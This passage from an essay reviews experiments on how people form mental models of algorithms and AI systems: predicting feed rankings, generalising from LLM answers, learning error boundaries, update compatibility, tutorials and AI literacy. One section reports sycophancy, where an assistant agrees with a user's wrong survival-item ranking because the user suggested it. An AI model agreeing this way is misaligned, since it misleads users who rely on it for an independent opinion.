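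The theory comes from the steps in building and using a mental model. A person has to notice what the system responds to, combine those observations into a model, and apply the model to a new case. Each condition makes one of these steps possible. Popowski and colleagues therefore conclude that an algorithm must meet all three conditions, and that nothing else matters, including how complex it is inside.

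They tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States, using 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from Twitter/X. Each person saw the work of only one algorithm and received no description of it. The experiment had three main phases:

1. **Exposure.** Participants spent at least a minute studying a feed of 12 posts, six that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low. They could add more posts if they wanted.
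2. **Training.** They saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right.
3. **Test.** They did the same for 30 more pairs without feedback, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer beyond 15.

Afterwards, they described how they thought the algorithm worked.

Participants averaged 85% correct on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other 20, where guessing would have given 50%. They scored 79.6% on the least predictable of the five, well above the 61.6% they scored on the most predictable of the others.

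One of the five algorithms ranked posts by toxicity, using scores from Perspective API, a deep-learning system for moderating online comments. No participant could have traced its calculations, but most people recognise an abusive post when they read one. Another just counted first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "my", and put the posts with the most at the top. People rarely notice pronouns when they read about politics, and participants predicted this algorithm correctly no more than about 60% of the time.

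The participants' descriptions suggest that finding the rule was the hard part. Those who described their algorithm completely correctly averaged 97.5% on the test, while those who were completely wrong averaged 55%. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that closely or completely matched their algorithm, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five predictable algorithms.

People who didn't find the rule tended to rely on what they already associated with social media. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other signs of engagement, 44% believed it used them. More than 50 participants said they had added features to their theory after getting practice questions wrong. One participant answered that the algorithm had "something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. This theory doesn't specify how the features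 combine, so it is hard to disprove and nearly useless for choosing between two posts.

### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

The experiment supports a weaker claim than "if and only if", partly because Popowski and colleagues themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classed a ranking by achievement as available because people often talk about social media rewarding posts about success, but classed a ranking by mentions of time as unavailable.

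The researchers had also seen earlier results that partly contradicted the theory. In a previous version of the study, people did well at predicting a ranking by likes divided by views, which the researchers had classed as not compact. Many of these participants were using other rules that happened to produce a similar order. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers lowered accuracy by choosing posts for which those rules didn't work. This supports their explanation, but they left the algorithm out of the final study, along with two others that were hard to classify. Algorithms chosen by someone who hadn't seen the earlier results would have been a tougher test of the theory.

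Alignment is the condition the study tests least well. Ten of the 25 algorithms failed it, and in five of these the researchers caused the failure by randomly swapping some of the posts' positions. This lowers the highest score anyone could expect. If the swaps reversed 30 of every 100 pairs, for example, someone who knew the rule perfectly would get only 70 right. Four of the other five relied on a classifier that wasn't accurate enough on political posts. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a person and an algorithm consistently disagree, for instance about which posts are caring.

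Some people predicted well without knowing the rule. Two participants whose algorithm counted pronouns got nearly every answer right by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old. Across the study, 8% of participants scored at least 80% even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with how it worked. So the conditions are, at most, necessary for good predictions on average.

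Availability also affects discovery more than prediction. Anyone who learned that a feed counts pronouns could predict its behavior by counting them. Participants in this study had a few minutes to find the rule on their own, but users of a real feed have months and can hear theories from other people.

The evidence that the conditions are sufficient comes from only five algorithms and an easy test, in which each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. People would probably do worse with two posts next to each other in a feed. The study also didn't include personalised feeds.

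The paper's main statistic actually understates the effect. It reports that the odds of a correct prediction (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 6.2 times higher for algorithms that met all three conditions than for those that met none. But 6.2 is only the three-way interaction, meaning the extra effect of meeting all three beyond what each condition and each pair of conditions contributes. To compare all with none, we need to add up all seven coefficients, which are logarithms of odds ratios:

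0.044 + 0.177 + 0.394 + 0.166 − 0.233 − 0.182 + 1.826 = 2.192

A coefficient of 2.192 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9. Only the last coefficient was statistically significant, but the others are too uncertain to rule out modest effects from one or two conditions alone.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Unlike a feed algorithm, which does one job, a chatbot does thousands, and users see it try only a few before deciding what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. It takes a question and an LLM's answer, and gives a person's belief about whether the same LLM will answer another question correctly.

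To measure it, they asked people online how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how an LLM had answered a different question, and asked whether this changed the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks (standard tests for LLMs), covering subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. They collected 18,972 of these judgments.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. A system's correct answer about a TV sitcom, for example, should not affect whether people expect it to do arithmetic correctly. The researchers therefore increasingly selected pairs that were likely to change beliefs. When people did change their beliefs, they did so fairly consistently. The researchers trained BERT, a small, old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one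 that didn't, it would identify the one that did about 81% of the time.

Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would change their mind after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. One participant explained that "the LLM had a problem with an easy question". That would be a good reason to doubt a person, since people who fail at easy questions usually fail at hard ones too, but it is a less reliable reason to doubt an LLM. Llama-2 70B, for instance, worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. In a smaller study with chemistry and logic questions, people's expectations matched the performance of other people better than that of LLMs.

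Because of this mismatch, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary LLMs. One answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The other also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees the weaker model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the stronger model solve the advanced problems reasonably assumes that it can solve the easier ones, and gives it all three kinds. If the user asks 100 questions of each kind, 100 of the 300 answers are wrong. The stronger model still gives twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

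The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real LLMs, using BERT to simulate what people would believe about each one after seeing a single answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the simulated beliefs are confident about answers that turn out to be right and doubtful about answers that turn out to be wrong. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, to represent a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

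The difference between first and last is only 0.013. Wrong answers dominate this version of the score, so both numbers mean roughly that the simulated users gave each model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. GPT-4 made fewer errors than Alpaca, but they were about as hard to foresee. The study doesn't show that real users got worse results from GPT-4, because nobody chose which questions to give it.

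All eight models are also old. Current LLMs answer far more of these benchmark questions correctly, so the rankings are of little use for judging them. But a lower error rate doesn't by itself make the remaining errors easier to predict.

### Do people expect an AI to be good at everything?

People could predict an LLM's failures better if they had an accurate idea of its strengths and weaknesses in different subjects. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, investigated this with item response theory, a method that schools and psychologists use to analyse tests. In its simplest form, a score depends on the person's ability minus the difficulty of the test:

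score = f(ability − difficulty)

Kelly and colleagues used people's guesses about an AI's scores to infer how able people believed the AI was and how hard they thought each set of questions was for it. With enough scores, researchers can use the same method to estimate pupils' ability and tests' difficulty, because a test that a whole class does badly on is probably hard, and a pupil who does badly on every test is probably weak.

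In one experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an "AI system" or another person. The researchers had matched the AI to real people so that both were about equally accurate on each topic. Two thirds of the participants learned the true scores after every set, while the rest received no feedback.

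Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their guesses better than one with a single overall ability. But they expected the AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. As a result, they underestimated the AI on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated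 Conversational AI* mentions a similar tendency to decide that an LLM either can or can't do something, with nothing in between.

The expectation may have been more reasonable than the word "bias" suggests. To match the human scores, the researchers picked language models separately for each topic, so the "AI system" could be several models presented as one. Participants could not have known this, and a single real model might have had more closely related abilities. Participants also saw only total scores, and they might have learned faster if they had seen which questions the AI got wrong.

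### Simple and consistent errors

Sometimes a user only needs to predict when an AI will be wrong, not what it will say. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". In *Beyond Accuracy*, they used a game to find out which error boundaries people can learn.

Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button that always gave the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to spot defects themselves.

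In one game, Marvin was wrong only about small circles. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to distrust Marvin's answers about small red circles, but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones. After several more losses, the player realised that colour didn't matter and made almost no further mistakes. The player needed several losses to find the right explanation because each loss was consistent with more than one.

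Players scored higher when a single rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as "red squares" and "small circles". They also tended to do worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. For a given number of visible features, however, scores rose when a single rule included more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

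The consistency of Marvin's errors also made a big difference. In some games, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects covered by the rule and always right about the objects outside it. More players learned to make the best choice as these games went on. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others, and the proportion of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

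The best strategy in this last version was still to compute the objects covered by the rule and accept Marvin's answer on the others. But accepting now earned an average of only 1 cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), instead of 4. Players following the right strategy also occasionally lost 16 cents, which could easily have convinced them that they had the wrong rule.

Each version of the game had only 25 players, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of the players they removed may have tried but failed to learn the pattern, so the results could make learning look easier than it is. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

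Outside a game, the user may not be able to see the feature that predicts a system's errors. Suppose an AI consistently misreads X-rays from one machine. Its errors will look random to a doctor who doesn't know which machine took each image.

### When an update changes the errors

An update to an AI can invalidate what users have learned about when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions with the more accurate version.

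Their compatibility score measures how far an update avoids this problem. It is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose an update raises an AI's accuracy from 80 to 90 cases out of 100, but only 70 of the original 80 stay right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
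|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 87.5%. The update fixed all 20 of the old errors but introduced ten new ones, all in cases where users had learned to trust the AI. A user who knew the old version perfectly would have relied on it for 80 cases, handled the other 20 alone and made no mistakes. If that user keeps the same habits after the update, they will accept ten wrong answers. With Marvin's payments, their earnings would fall from $3.20 to $1.20, although the AI has become more accurate.

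Bansal and colleagues tested this in the Marvin game. Players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for instance, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without the update. For others, the new version misjudged objects that the old one had judged correctly, and they earned less than players whose Marvin was never updated. Their results steadied as they learned the new pattern of errors, so they might have come out ahead with more time.

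Ordinary training methods don't prevent new errors. The researchers trained models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether hospital patients would die and whether borrowers would fail to repay. They trained each model on 200 examples, then trained a replacement on 5,000. All the replacements were better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. At the lowest score, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases the old model had got right. The increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is drastic, so a routine update might cause less disruption.

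Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new model during training for mistakes on examples that the old one got right. Simply training it to imitate the old model would teach it the old mistakes too. In these tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing for very high compatibility could make the new model noticeably less accurate.

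## Does teaching people how a system works make them use it better?

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work so that they can better decide when to rely on them. But people make phone calls every day without knowing how the telephone network works. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) saw strong intuitions both that understanding a system helps people use it and that people can manage without understanding it, and ran two experiments to find out when an explanation helps.

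### Firing the phasers

Their device was a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Of the 40 people in the first experiment, half learned the operating procedures by rote. The other half first learned that the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the Starship Enterprise in the television series Star Trek. They read that power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators that stored it, and that the knob and buttons released it from one accumulator to the phasers. They also studied a diagram of these parts and had to answer every quiz question correctly before moving on.

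Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for when a part had failed. They took a test straight afterwards, a second test in which they could look for shortcuts, and a third a week later.

| | Learned how it works first | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
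| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The groups differed most in their use of shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had built unnecessary steps into some of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stayed off, neither accumulator could receive power, so selecting one and pressing its button was pointless. People who knew how the power flowed could work this out, while the others had little reason to skip a step they had memorised.

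However, people spent an average of 1,141 seconds (about 19 minutes) learning the explanation, and it saved them only about 760 seconds of training. Someone who needed to operate the panel just once would have done better to learn by rote.

People also didn't always use what they had learned. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire. The fault had to be in the phasers, so trying the second accumulator was pointless. About 80% of the people who had learned how the device worked tried it anyway, as did 90% of the others. The explanation may also have encouraged one kind of mistake. People who had received it were more likely to decide, without pressing the button to check, that the phasers couldn't fire. This accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the other group's.

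In the second experiment, ten new people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had learned how the device worked took an average of 7.4 actions to fire the phasers for the first time; the minimum was seven. Four of the other five took an average of 26 actions to find a sequence that needed only five. Some suspected a trick, and one told the researchers, "You guys are changing the rules". With practice, the second group became almost as efficient as the first.

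Kieras and Bovair concluded that an explanation of a device helps only if people can use it to work out what to do. An explanation should therefore help most when a device is new, when something has gone wrong, or when people have forgotten the procedure. It should make little difference to a routine they already know well.

### Which part of the explanation helped?

The Star Trek lesson combined an entertaining story, some invented physics and information about the controls. Kieras (1984) separated these in an experiment with 30 people, reported in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. One group received the full lesson. Another received the same information about the controls without the story, so the phasers became a "pulser" with no stated purpose. A third read about the physics of phasers, including antimatter and dilithium crystals, but learned nothing about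 the controls. The last group received neither. Everyone then had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations.

| Average number of actions tried | With the story | Without the story |
|---|---|---|
| Told what each control connects to | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Not told | 17.7 | 24.3 |

Telling people what each control was connected to reduced their average from 21.0 actions to 6.3. The story made no significant difference. However, the two groups that weren't told about the controls had only five people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Kieras concluded that people needed to know which switch sent power where, but not why the device had an energy booster or how an accumulator stored power.

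This result suggests that a lesson on how a company trains an LLM, even if accurate and interesting, could be no more useful than the pages on dilithium crystals if it doesn't help people decide what to type or which answers to check.

### Lessons for searching

Borgman's library catalogue study was also a training experiment. Half the students read an introduction that compared the computerised catalogue to a card catalogue and explained AND and OR as ways of combining sets of cards. The others read general background and a one-sentence definition of each operator. Both groups studied the same worked examples, but with different notes. Students who passed an initial test then attempted five simple searches and ten complex ones that combined different kinds of information, such as an author and a subject.

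The two groups did equally well on the simple searches. According to the abstract, the students who had read the card catalogue explanation performed better on the complex ones, but the difference in correct answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Borgman still considered the hypothesis supported, partly because the two groups approached the complex searches in clearly different ways, but a different approach isn't necessarily a better one. With only 28 students in the analysis, the experiment also can't rule out a useful benefit.

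The card catalogue explanation didn't help the students who struggled most, since the same proportion of both groups failed the initial test. It also didn't help students describe the system, since six of the eight who couldn't had read the explanation.

Colaric (2003), in *Instruction for Web Searching*, gave undergraduates one of three printed lessons about web search engines. The first used worked examples of queries, the second explained how a search engine works, and the third added illustrations to that explanation. Colaric randomly assigned students to a lesson within each of ten classes and analysed the results of 173 students. After the lesson, the students answered five factual questions, described what an engine would do with two queries, and wrote queries for three topics. They had taken a similar test before the lesson, and Colaric adjusted the final scores for the earlier ones.

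| Lesson | Facts (out of 5) | Describing how a search works (out of 12) | Writing queries (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 3.36 | 5.07 | 9.51 |
| Explanation | 4.33 | 5.88 | 8.60 |
| Explanation with illustrations | 4.27 | 5.63 | 8.45 |

Students who read an explanation knew more facts than students whose lesson used examples, but this is unsurprising because the lesson with examples left out the answers to two of the five questions. The explanation group's descriptions of how a search works were not significantly better. Colaric suggests the scoring may have been too insensitive to show a difference. Many of the points were for explaining AND and OR, which the examples also covered.

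The students who had studied examples wrote the best queries, but the difference between the lessons was not statistically significant. The paper reports that it was, with an F statistic of 14.19 (a larger F is stronger evidence that a factor matters). In the paper's own table, however, 14.19 is the value for students' earlier scores, which shows only that those who wrote good queries before the lesson tended to write good ones afterwards. The value for the lessons is 2.68, which the table does not mark as significant and which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. The experiment provides weak evidence that examples taught query writing better, and no evidence that explanations did.

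The average query-writing score across all three groups rose from 5.54 to 8.88. Some of this gain may have come from taking a similar test twice, and there was no group without a lesson to compare against.

Colaric plausibly suggests that explanations might have got in the way because students had to learn what to type and what the engine would do with it at the same time. Students who read an explanation also took about two minutes longer over the lesson and test. Among students with the lowest initial query scores, those who studied examples later scored 8.81 and those who read the illustrated explanation scored 5.57. This subgroup was small, but the result fits the idea that beginners should learn what to do before they learn why it works.

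The test also gave the explanations little chance to help. Students wrote their queries on paper and never saw any results, so they didn't have to work out why a search had failed or what to change. Kieras and Bovair would expect an explanation to help most with those tasks.

### Five days with a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues gave people more time with a real system. They randomly assigned 62 people to a short or a long tutorial on a music recommender called AuPair. Only one participant reported any familiarity with computer science. Users created radio stations by naming an artist, then adjusted them by rating songs or asking for more or less of a certain kind of music.

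The short tutorial took 15 minutes and covered how to use AuPair. The long one took 30 minutes and also explained how AuPair works internally. For example, everyone learned that AuPair plays music by similar artists, but only the long-tutorial group learned how it judges similarity. It compares the words people use to describe each artist, giving more weight to distinctive words than common ones. Someone who knows this could work out that asking for "Merseybeat" should steer a station better than asking for "oldies".

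Participants then used AuPair at home as they liked. The researchers asked them to listen for at least two hours and create at least three stations before returning on the fifth day.

The long tutorial improved people's understanding. Those who received it scored higher on comprehension straight afterwards (p = 0.004) and still did on day five (p < 0.001). They remembered what they had been taught, and the people who missed the tutorial didn't catch up just by using the system.

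It is much less clear that this understanding got people better music. There is no objective test of a good playlist, so Kulesza and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with AuPair's choices. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.129), and final comprehension scores didn't predict it either (p = 0.272).

The paper puts more weight on how much each person's comprehension score changed over the five days. According to the abstract, people who improved most were "significantly more likely" to get the recommender to work to their satisfaction. But this relationship narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and improvement accounted for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. People who improved more were significantly more likely to say that the result had been worth their effort (p = 0.041), but this relationship was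 nearly as weak.

Even a stronger relationship wouldn't show that better understanding caused the satisfaction, because the researchers randomly assigned only the tutorials, not how much each person's understanding improved. A person who enjoyed the music might have paid more attention to what the controls did. A person who misread several questions on the first day also had more room to improve than someone who started with a high score.

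Kulesza and colleagues argue that understanding came before the adjustments. In the long-tutorial group, people whose scores improved more also made more adjustments to their stations, while the short-tutorial group showed no such pattern. If making adjustments were enough to teach people how AuPair worked, both groups should have shown the pattern. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude the possibility that the adjustments caused the improvement, though only in people whom the tutorial had prepared to learn from them.

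The long tutorial may have made people more confident with computers in general. On a questionnaire about tackling unfamiliar software, 22 of the 30 people in the long-tutorial group scored higher at the end than at the start, compared with 16 of the 32 in the other group. The paper reports a significant result, but its test compares the long-tutorial group with an even split. A direct comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.06. The extra information did no obvious harm, since both groups found AuPair about equally demanding to use.

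Satisfaction may have been a poor measure of how well people controlled the recommender, because even someone who understood AuPair perfectly could not make it play artists missing from its library. The library had songs by about 5,300 artists, while the commercial service Pandora had more than 80,000. One participant called the system excellent but said it needed more music.

### A writing assistant with planted errors

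Rismani and colleagues used a task in which success was easier to measure. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter for a customer service job at a fictional company. The assistant, CoAuthor, ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When the writer pressed Tab, CoAuthor offered up to five ways to continue the text. The writer could insert one, ignore them all, or type an instruction such as "use positive language" to influence the next set.

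The researchers had changed CoAuthor so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake. They chose these mistakes because people can easily recognise and fix them, and rarely disagree about them.

Before writing, 24 people watched a four-minute video on how to use CoAuthor. The other 24 watched a nine-minute video that also covered how it worked. The longer video explained that an LLM generates a list of suggestions and the software filters them before showing them to the writer. It also gave examples of how the writer's text and instructions affect the results. The researchers expected the longer video to help people write better letters and accept fewer faulty suggestions.

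It did teach people about the mechanism. For instance, 79% of those who had seen it knew that CoAuthor filters its suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. But the people who had seen it wrote letters with more errors, according to the writing checker Grammarly. The difference was moderately large, at 0.67 standard deviations.

| Average per person | Video on use | Video on use and mechanism | p-value |
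|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions accepted, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Share of requests that led to an accepted suggestion | 65.1% | 68.5% | 0.253 |
| Rating of how easy CoAuthor was to use (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 |

Both groups were fairly careful, on average choosing faulty suggestions much less often than the roughly 40% expected from random picking. Everyone noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, and some people accepted a faulty suggestion and then corrected it. The two groups' letters were similar in relevance, clarity and tone. The mechanism video may have made people less likely to catch small errors, but it didn't make their writing worse in general.

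### How strong is the evidence that the lesson backfired?

The researchers had predicted that the mechanism group would make fewer errors, and they report a one-sided test. A one-sided test of that prediction can't count a result in the opposite direction as significant. This doesn't matter much, because a two-sided test of the same difference gives a p-value of about 0.025.

A more serious problem is that more native English speakers happened to watch the shorter video (16 of 24) than the longer one (10 of 24). When the researchers adjusted for native language, the mechanism video's effect on accepting faulty suggestions was no longer significant (p = 0.073 for the number accepted per word and p = 0.132 for the share that were faulty). They don't report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where it may matter more. People typed about 60% of their letters themselves, so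 Grammarly also counted mistakes that had nothing to do with CoAuthor.

The tests on faulty suggestions were also exploratory. The researchers ran them to understand the unexpected result for the letters and did not correct for the number of tests, which increases the risk of a chance finding. An earlier pilot study gives another reason for caution, because it found the opposite pattern. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who learned only how to use CoAuthor contained errors, compared with 11% for those who also learned how it worked. The pilot's eight participants are too few to show a benefit, but the main study's sample was not very large either.

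Even if the difference is real, the explanation of the mechanism may not have caused it. The second video was twice as long, so people may have been more tired or less attentive when they began to write. A fairer comparison would have added five minutes of unrelated material to the shorter video.

Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one plausible interpretation, that people who understood CoAuthor better may have trusted it too much. They didn't measure this directly, since the survey had no questions about trust. The mechanism group did rate CoAuthor easier to use, but the difference was not significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once, and ease of use is not the same as trust. Both groups gave low ratings when asked whether the suggestions were error-free, averaging 2.13 out of 5 in the mechanism group and 1.71 in the other.

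The researchers also mention other explanations. People who had learned how their words shaped the suggestions may have concentrated on content and missed small mistakes. Some may have cared more about finishing quickly than about perfect spelling. The results don't show which of these explanations is right.

### Does the lesson match the task?

These experiments are easier to reconcile if we ask whether each lesson helped people make the decisions they faced. The phaser lesson covered what each control did, and the task was to choose the right one. The long AuPair tutorial explained how the recommender responded to each adjustment, and the comprehension questions tested whether people knew which adjustment to make. But the tutorial couldn't add missing artists to the library, which may be one reason satisfaction improved less than understanding.

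The CoAuthor video explained where suggestions came from, but avoiding errors in the letters depended on proofreading. Knowing that an LLM predicts likely text doesn't help anyone notice that a verb should be plural. That knowledge could even mislead people here, because LLMs rarely make basic spelling mistakes on their own. An accurate explanation would have said that this version of CoAuthor deliberately added errors to two in five suggestions, but the researchers could hardly say so without ruining the experiment. Hearing that CoAuthor filters its suggestions may also have led some people to assume that it removes bad ones.

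The same video might have helped with a different kind of error. Suppose CoAuthor had suggested the phrase "your award-winning support team". A user who thought CoAuthor looked up facts about the employer might leave the phrase in, while one who knew that it predicts a plausible continuation would have good reason to check whether the team had won an award.

Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood how it worked were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only how to use its controls. In this case, how the system works determines when the driver has to step in.

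This explanation is still a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it by giving people equally long lessons on either how to use an assistant or how it works, then planting either spelling mistakes or invented facts in its suggestions. If the match between lesson and task is what matters, the lesson on how the assistant works should help people catch invented facts but make little difference to how many spelling mistakes they catch.

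Confidence may also help users in one task and hurt them in another. A listener who feels confident enough to adjust a radio station risks hearing a few bad songs and can easily undo the change, but a job applicant who skips a final read-through out of confidence may send an employer a letter full of mistakes.

### Lessons in AI literacy

AI literacy lessons try to teach people what AI systems can do, how they work and how to use them sensibly. Many evaluations of these lessons rely on people's own reports of what they know. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for example, 141 people played the part of an LLM going through its training. Afterwards, they reported higher AI literacy than the 133 people in a control group, with average scores of 55.22 and 51.44. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The paper suggests this was because both groups' lessons discussed AI's limitations.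 If so, people can become more cautious about AI without learning how companies train it.

Two other 2026 trials measured how people used an AI after a lesson. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 students in grades 8 and 9, aged roughly 13 to 15. During a science task, the students could accept a suggested prompt or write their own. Some suggestions were clear, while others left out details the LLM needed to give a useful answer.

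Students who had attended the two-hour workshop were, on average, about 16 percentage points less likely to accept the suggested prompts. When they did accept a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for students who had not attended. This is a large difference in behaviour after so little teaching, and it involved the skills the task required.

However, the study was a quasi-experiment. The researchers did not assign students to the workshop purely at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The comparison of follow-up questions also covers only students who accepted a vague prompt. Fewer workshop students did so, and those who did may not have been typical of their group.

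The paper also reports that workshop students were better at judging whether the LLM's answers were correct. Its evidence is that clear prompts improved judgments more in the workshop group than in the other group. This doesn't necessarily mean that workshop students were any better at judging answers to vague prompts, which are the answers students most need to be careful about.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training could help with sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people did survival tasks before and after being trained to write prompts. In each task, they ranked items on their own, discussed them with an AI assistant, and then made a final decision. Some participants received general prompt training, while others received training focused on sycophancy.

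Users can unknowingly lead an assistant to agree with them. Suppose someone tells the assistant that a compass is the most important item for surviving in the desert and asks whether it agrees. The assistant may say yes because the user suggested it, and the user then feels more certain because they seem to have a second opinion. The user would do better to ask for the assistant's ranking before sharing their own.

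The training significantly improved the assistant's advice by making it less likely to copy people's wrong rankings. But mistakes already in the conversation could still affect later advice. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that better prompting and AI literacy may not be enough, and that the systems should do more to encourage critical thinking. People can learn not to ask leading questions, but will find it harder to keep a mistaken belief out of the conversation if they don't know it is mistaken.

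## Do explanations shown during use improve understanding?

An explanation shown during use can cover why the software has just done something odd, which a lesson given before people start work can't. It might appear beside a recommended song, a predicted price or a chatbot's answer, when people have a reason to read it.

A local explanation covers a single output. If a spam filter hides an email from a new dentist, "This message links to an unfamiliar site" explains why. "The filter would have let it through if the sender had been in your contacts" explains why the filter didn't do what the user wanted. A global explanation covers the whole system, for example by listing everything the filter checks and describing how it combines the results. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, point out that global explanations can reveal biases but are hard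 to produce for complex models. Users can also form a broader understanding of the system from many local explanations.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the system did, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. If an email filter hid a dentist's email because of its font, saying that a link in the email was the reason would be plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every calculation would be faithful, but most people would learn nothing from it.

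People especially want to know why a system did something when it surprises them, according to Lim and colleagues (cited by Anderson and colleagues). In another study by the same group (cited by Kulesza and colleagues), one type of explanation helped people understand the output of decision trees, programs that reach a decision through a series of simple tests.

### Does an explanation need to be true, complete or both?

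In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. They asked 17 people with no background in computer science to name five artists for a playlist. A recommender then found the 15 listeners with the most similar tastes among 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and picked 20 artists they often played. It chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees, each of which predicted whether the participant would like a song, based on features such as tempo and loudness. The songs with the most favourable predictions went on the playlist.

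Participants listened to up to eight songs and received printed explanations. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the recommender had chosen it.

The soundest explanations described the real method. For example, on the sheet for "Breed" by Nirvana, the participant read that the computer had made 100 predictions, 93 of them favourable. The sheet showed four of these predictions, each with its own requirements for features such as danceability and loudness. The least sound explanations replaced the 100 trees with one rule about one feature. The sheet for "In Your Light" by Gotye gave danceability as the only reason and marked tempo, loudness, energy and three other features as unused. This rule roughly matched the recommender's choices, but the recommender didn't use it to make them.

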